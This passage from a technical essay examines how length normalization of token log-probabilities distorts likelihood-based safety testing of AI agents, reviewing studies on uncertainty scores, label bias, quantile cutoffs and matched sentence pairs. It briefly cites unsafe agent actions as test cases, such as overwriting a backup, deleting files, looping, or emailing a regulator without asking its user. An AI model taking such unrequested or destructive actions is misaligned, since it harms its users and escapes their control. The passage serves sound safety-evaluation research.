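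Loops score even better after averaging. The looping office agent described earlier makes the same call 20 times, with a total probability of 0.00024. An ordinary run chooses among five equally suitable calls at each step. The geometric mean per call is 0.66 for the loop and 0.20 for the ordinary run. If the loop continues to 200 calls, its geometric mean rises to 0.93. Adding a fixed bonus per token has a similar effect. With a bonus of 0.5 nats, a loop whose tokens each have a log-probability of −0.03 gains 0.47 nats per repeated token.

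Averaging also can't change the order of two runs of equal length, because it divides both log-probabilities by the same number. A garbled command that outranks a sensible one of the same length will still outrank it after averaging.

### Evidence from scoring answers

Researchers have measured the effects of length correction mainly in two other uses of token probabilities: deciding which of a model's answers to trust, and having a model choose among labels.

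Vashurin and colleagues tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on translation, and two of them on news summaries and school mathematics. They took 2,000 examples from each data set and measured how a model's uncertainty changed with the length of its output. The slopes below are for Llama 3.1 8B, after rescaling. A positive slope means that measured uncertainty rises with length.

| Task | Slope for minus the total log-probability | Slope for minus the average per token |
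|---|---|---|
| German-to-English translation (2014 set) | +0.445 | −0.076 |
| News summaries | +0.142 | −0.261 |
| School mathematics | +0.418 | −0.109 |

Averaging reversed the length bias in all three tasks, and for summaries the new bias was larger than the original. Longer summaries were slightly better, so some of the new bias toward them may be justified. In mathematics the reversal was plainly a mistake, because longer solutions were more often wrong but the average made them look more certain.

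Subtracting the fitted line improved how well the scores ranked outputs by quality, measured on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. In mathematics, the correction raised the per-token average's result from 0.30 to 0.38 for Llama and from 0.25 to 0.36 for Gemma 2 9B. For summaries, the average gain was only 0.01. In both tasks, the method needs some outputs of known quality so that it can keep any real relationship between length and quality. For an agent, it would need trajectories whose realism is already known, and a tester who had those could use them to judge realism directly.

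Vashurin and colleagues also caution that a linear correction for length may not be enough for dialogue or multi-step reasoning, where uncertainty can change from one phase to the next. An agent's run has such phases because it alternates between free-form reasoning and rigidly formatted tool calls.

The bias reverses partly because later tokens are often easy to predict from earlier ones. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) studied this with models that sort texts into categories. Using raw probabilities, Llama 3.1 8B chose short labels such as "Sports" too often. With averaging, it too often chose labels such as "Business & Finance", whose last word is almost certain after the first two tokens. If "Sports" has a probability of 0.30 and the three tokens of "Business & Finance" have 0.10, 0.90 and 0.99, the longer label has a lower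 total probability (0.089) but a higher geometric mean (0.45).

Averaging made little difference to accuracy across eight data sets. Accuracy here means macro-F1, which penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned labels and gives every label equal weight.

| Model | Total probability | Geometric mean | Geometric mean, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.2 | 54.7 | 63.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 48.7 | 60.3 |

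The calibrated version divides each label's geometric mean by the geometric mean the same label gets when the input is empty or meaningless, such as "N/A". This removes much of the advantage that familiar phrases have. The correction is hard to apply to agents, because a tester has no fixed list of trajectories to compare and no obviously neutral task to give the agent. The result would also measure how much a task raises the probability of an action, rather than how often the agent takes it.

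The problem does carry over to tool calls, because they are full of brackets, quotation marks and field names that the model can predict almost perfectly. The call delete_file(notes) from the first example has five tokens, a probability of 0.087 and a geometric mean of 0.61. If a wordier format adds 20 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, the call's probability falls slightly, to 0.071, but its geometric mean rises to 0.90. This rise comes from the added formatting, since the agent still takes the same action about as often.

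### When averaging makes error detection worse

In *TokUR*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared scores with and without averaging on mathematics problems. The TokUR method makes small random changes to a model's weights and measures the resulting uncertainty about the next token. They also tested the log-probability and two other measures of confidence: Self-Certainty, which is higher when a model's next-token probabilities are further from uniform, and DeepConf, which uses the log-probabilities of the top few candidates for each token.

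For Llama 3.2 1B, the table shows the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores better than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Score | Competition problems, averaged | Competition problems, summed | School problems, averaged | School problems, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 55.4% | 79.4% | 69.0% | 73.7% |
| TokUR (total uncertainty) | 57.1% | 80.6% | 70.9% | 75.1% |
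| Self-Certainty | 71.2% | 23.8% | 73.4% | 34.4% |
| DeepConf | 71.8% | 25.8% | 75.7% | 38.8% |

Averaging made the log-probability almost useless on the competition problems. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar, with 55.4% for the average and 81.4% for the sum. But much of the sum's success comes from length. Ranking shorter answers as better, without using the probabilities, scored 76.3% on the competition problems and 65.7% on the school ones.

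Length also explains why Self-Certainty and DeepConf do so badly without averaging. Both give each token a positive score, so summing the scores favors long answers. Summed Self-Certainty gets 23.8%, almost exactly what ranking longer answers higher would give.

Whether averaging helps therefore depends on whether length predicts quality in the task. A translation's length depends mostly on the length of its source, and its quality barely varies with length. Vashurin and colleagues found that Llama's average ranked translations better than its total on all eight data sets when they measured quality with the automatic metric MetricX, but on only three when they used another metric, COMET. In mathematics, long answers are more often wrong, so correcting for length discards useful information.

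An agent's run may be long because the task is hard, because the agent is careful or because it is stuck in a loop, and a single correction can't be right for all three. These experiments also compared answers to different questions and checked whether they were correct, whereas a tester with a likelihood budget compares runs of the same task and wants to know whether they are realistic. The evidence shows that averaging doesn't reliably remove the effect of length, but not how large the remaining bias would be for agents.

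### A normalized score is not a probability

If an agent chooses between two equally likely tokens ten times, it can write 1,024 sequences, each with a probability of 1 in 1,024. Those probabilities add up to 1. The geometric mean of the token probabilities in each sequence is 0.5, and these means add up to 512. Adding the geometric means of all the unsafe sequences would therefore not give the rate of unsafe behavior.

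Normalized scores also make importance weights wrong. In the earlier importance sampling example, 50 of 100 draws were unsafe, each with a weight of 0.0002, which gave the correct rate of one in 10,000. If the outputs are 100 tokens long and the tester divides geometric means instead of probabilities, each weight becomes 0.0002 to the power of 1/100, or about 0.92. The estimated rate is then 46%.

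Averaging loses no information if the tester also records the length, because multiplying the average log-probability by the number of tokens gives the total. The tester can therefore sort runs by the average and still compute rates from the totals.

### Cutoffs based on the median or a quantile

Lin and colleagues describe their cutoff for agents as a fraction of the probability of a "typical" opening of the same length. The median would fit that description better than the mean. The table again uses the invented model that chooses between one common token and ten rare ones at each step. It shows the share of the model's own samples that a cutoff would admit when ε is 10⁻⁴.

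| Tokens | Cutoff at ε times the mean probability | Cutoff at ε times the median probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 99% |
| 50 | 25% | 88% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 80% |
| 200 | 0.015% | 73% |

The median is much better, and its cutoff can never exclude more than half of the samples. It is also easier to estimate, since it doesn't depend on whether one very probable response appears in the sample. The share of samples that pass still falls with length, because ε sets the cutoff a fixed 9.2 nats below the median while the spread of log-probabilities grows with the square root of the length. In this example the standard deviation is about 4 nats at 10 tokens and 43 at 1,000. Subtracting a fitted line leaves the same problem, since a run 20 nats below the line would be very unusual at 10 tokens but ordinary at 1,000.

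A quantile cutoff adjusts for the spread as well. If the tester excludes the least probable 1% of runs at each length, about 99% of ordinary runs count at every length. This also corrects the bias toward short refusals. The earlier agent with short refusals and long unsafe runs had a safety score of 0.99998 under Lin and colleagues' cutoff. With the quantile cutoff, its score would be 0.901, compared with a true rate of 0.90.

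But a cutoff that admits nearly everything the model normally writes gives almost the same answer as counting safe runs, and it leaves too many sequences to search. At 100 tokens, the cutoff based on the mean allows at most four rare tokens, which leaves about 39 billion sequences. The cutoff at the 1% quantile allows up to 17, which leaves about 7 × 10³⁵. The cutoff based on the mean is practical to search only because it excludes most of what the model normally writes.

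A quantile cutoff also doesn't separate common behaviors from rare ones. In the same example, the log-probabilities of 500-token runs have a standard deviation of about 30 nats. Replacing one common token with a one-in-a-million token lowers a run's log-probability by only 13.7 nats, so most runs with such a token would stay above the cutoff. But if the agent becomes erratic whenever a certain behavior occurs, the excluded 1% could contain every run with that behavior, even if it occurs in one run out of 200.

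Loops would also pass, because the cutoff has no upper limit. A tester could add one by also excluding the most probable 1% of runs, leaving roughly the typical set. That would suit a description of ordinary behavior, but it would remove a kind of failure that occurs in practice from a safety test. The tester would also still have to choose the percentage.

Estimating a low quantile takes more samples than estimating a median. Out of 1,000 runs, only ten are in the lowest 1%, and at lengths that few runs reach there may be none. The tester could group runs of similar length, but this would bring back some of the effect of length within each group.

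### Matched comparisons

Another approach is to compare only almost identical texts, so that no correction is needed. Kauf and colleagues did this in 2024 with pairs of plausible and implausible sentences from earlier psychology experiments.

They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. Besides the swapped sentences, they used 395 pairs that differed in one word, such as an actor winning an award or a battle. The more plausible sentence had the higher probability in 91 to 93% of these pairs. Instruction tuning usually made little difference, but for pairs with two people, such as the nanny and the boy, it lowered Mistral's accuracy from 82% to 73%.

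Asking the models directly was less reliable. With the best wording of the question, the tuned version of Mistral chose the more plausible sentence in 84% of the pairs with two people, which was more accurate than using its log-probabilities. The other two models did no better than chance with any wording. These models are old, and newer ones may answer such questions far better, so this is weak evidence against asking a current model to judge realism.

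Later work showed that matched pairs can still mislead. Michaelov and colleagues also used closely matched sentences, about parking tickets, yet word association often led models to favor the impossible event. Holding length and most of the wording fixed removes their influence, but the words that differ can still affect the probabilities through their associations.

Testers can sometimes build a matched pair at a single point in an agent's run. For example, in a command that copies one file over another, the order of the two names decides whether the agent restores a damaged file from its backup or overwrites the backup with the damaged file. Both commands contain the same words and follow the same history. If the safe command has a probability of 0.2 and the dangerous one 0.001, the agent is 200 times as likely to write the safe command at that point.

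This is rarely possible with whole trajectories. Once the agent writes one command instead of the other, the environment responds differently, and the two runs soon differ in text, length and the choices the agent faces. Many unsafe actions also have no safe counterpart with nearly the same wording. An agent that emails a regulator could instead have asked its user, written a report or done nothing, but none of these is a small edit of the email.

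Even a perfect pair gives only a ratio, so to learn how often the agent overwrites the backup, the tester also needs to know how often the agent reaches that point and how many other commands would do the same damage.
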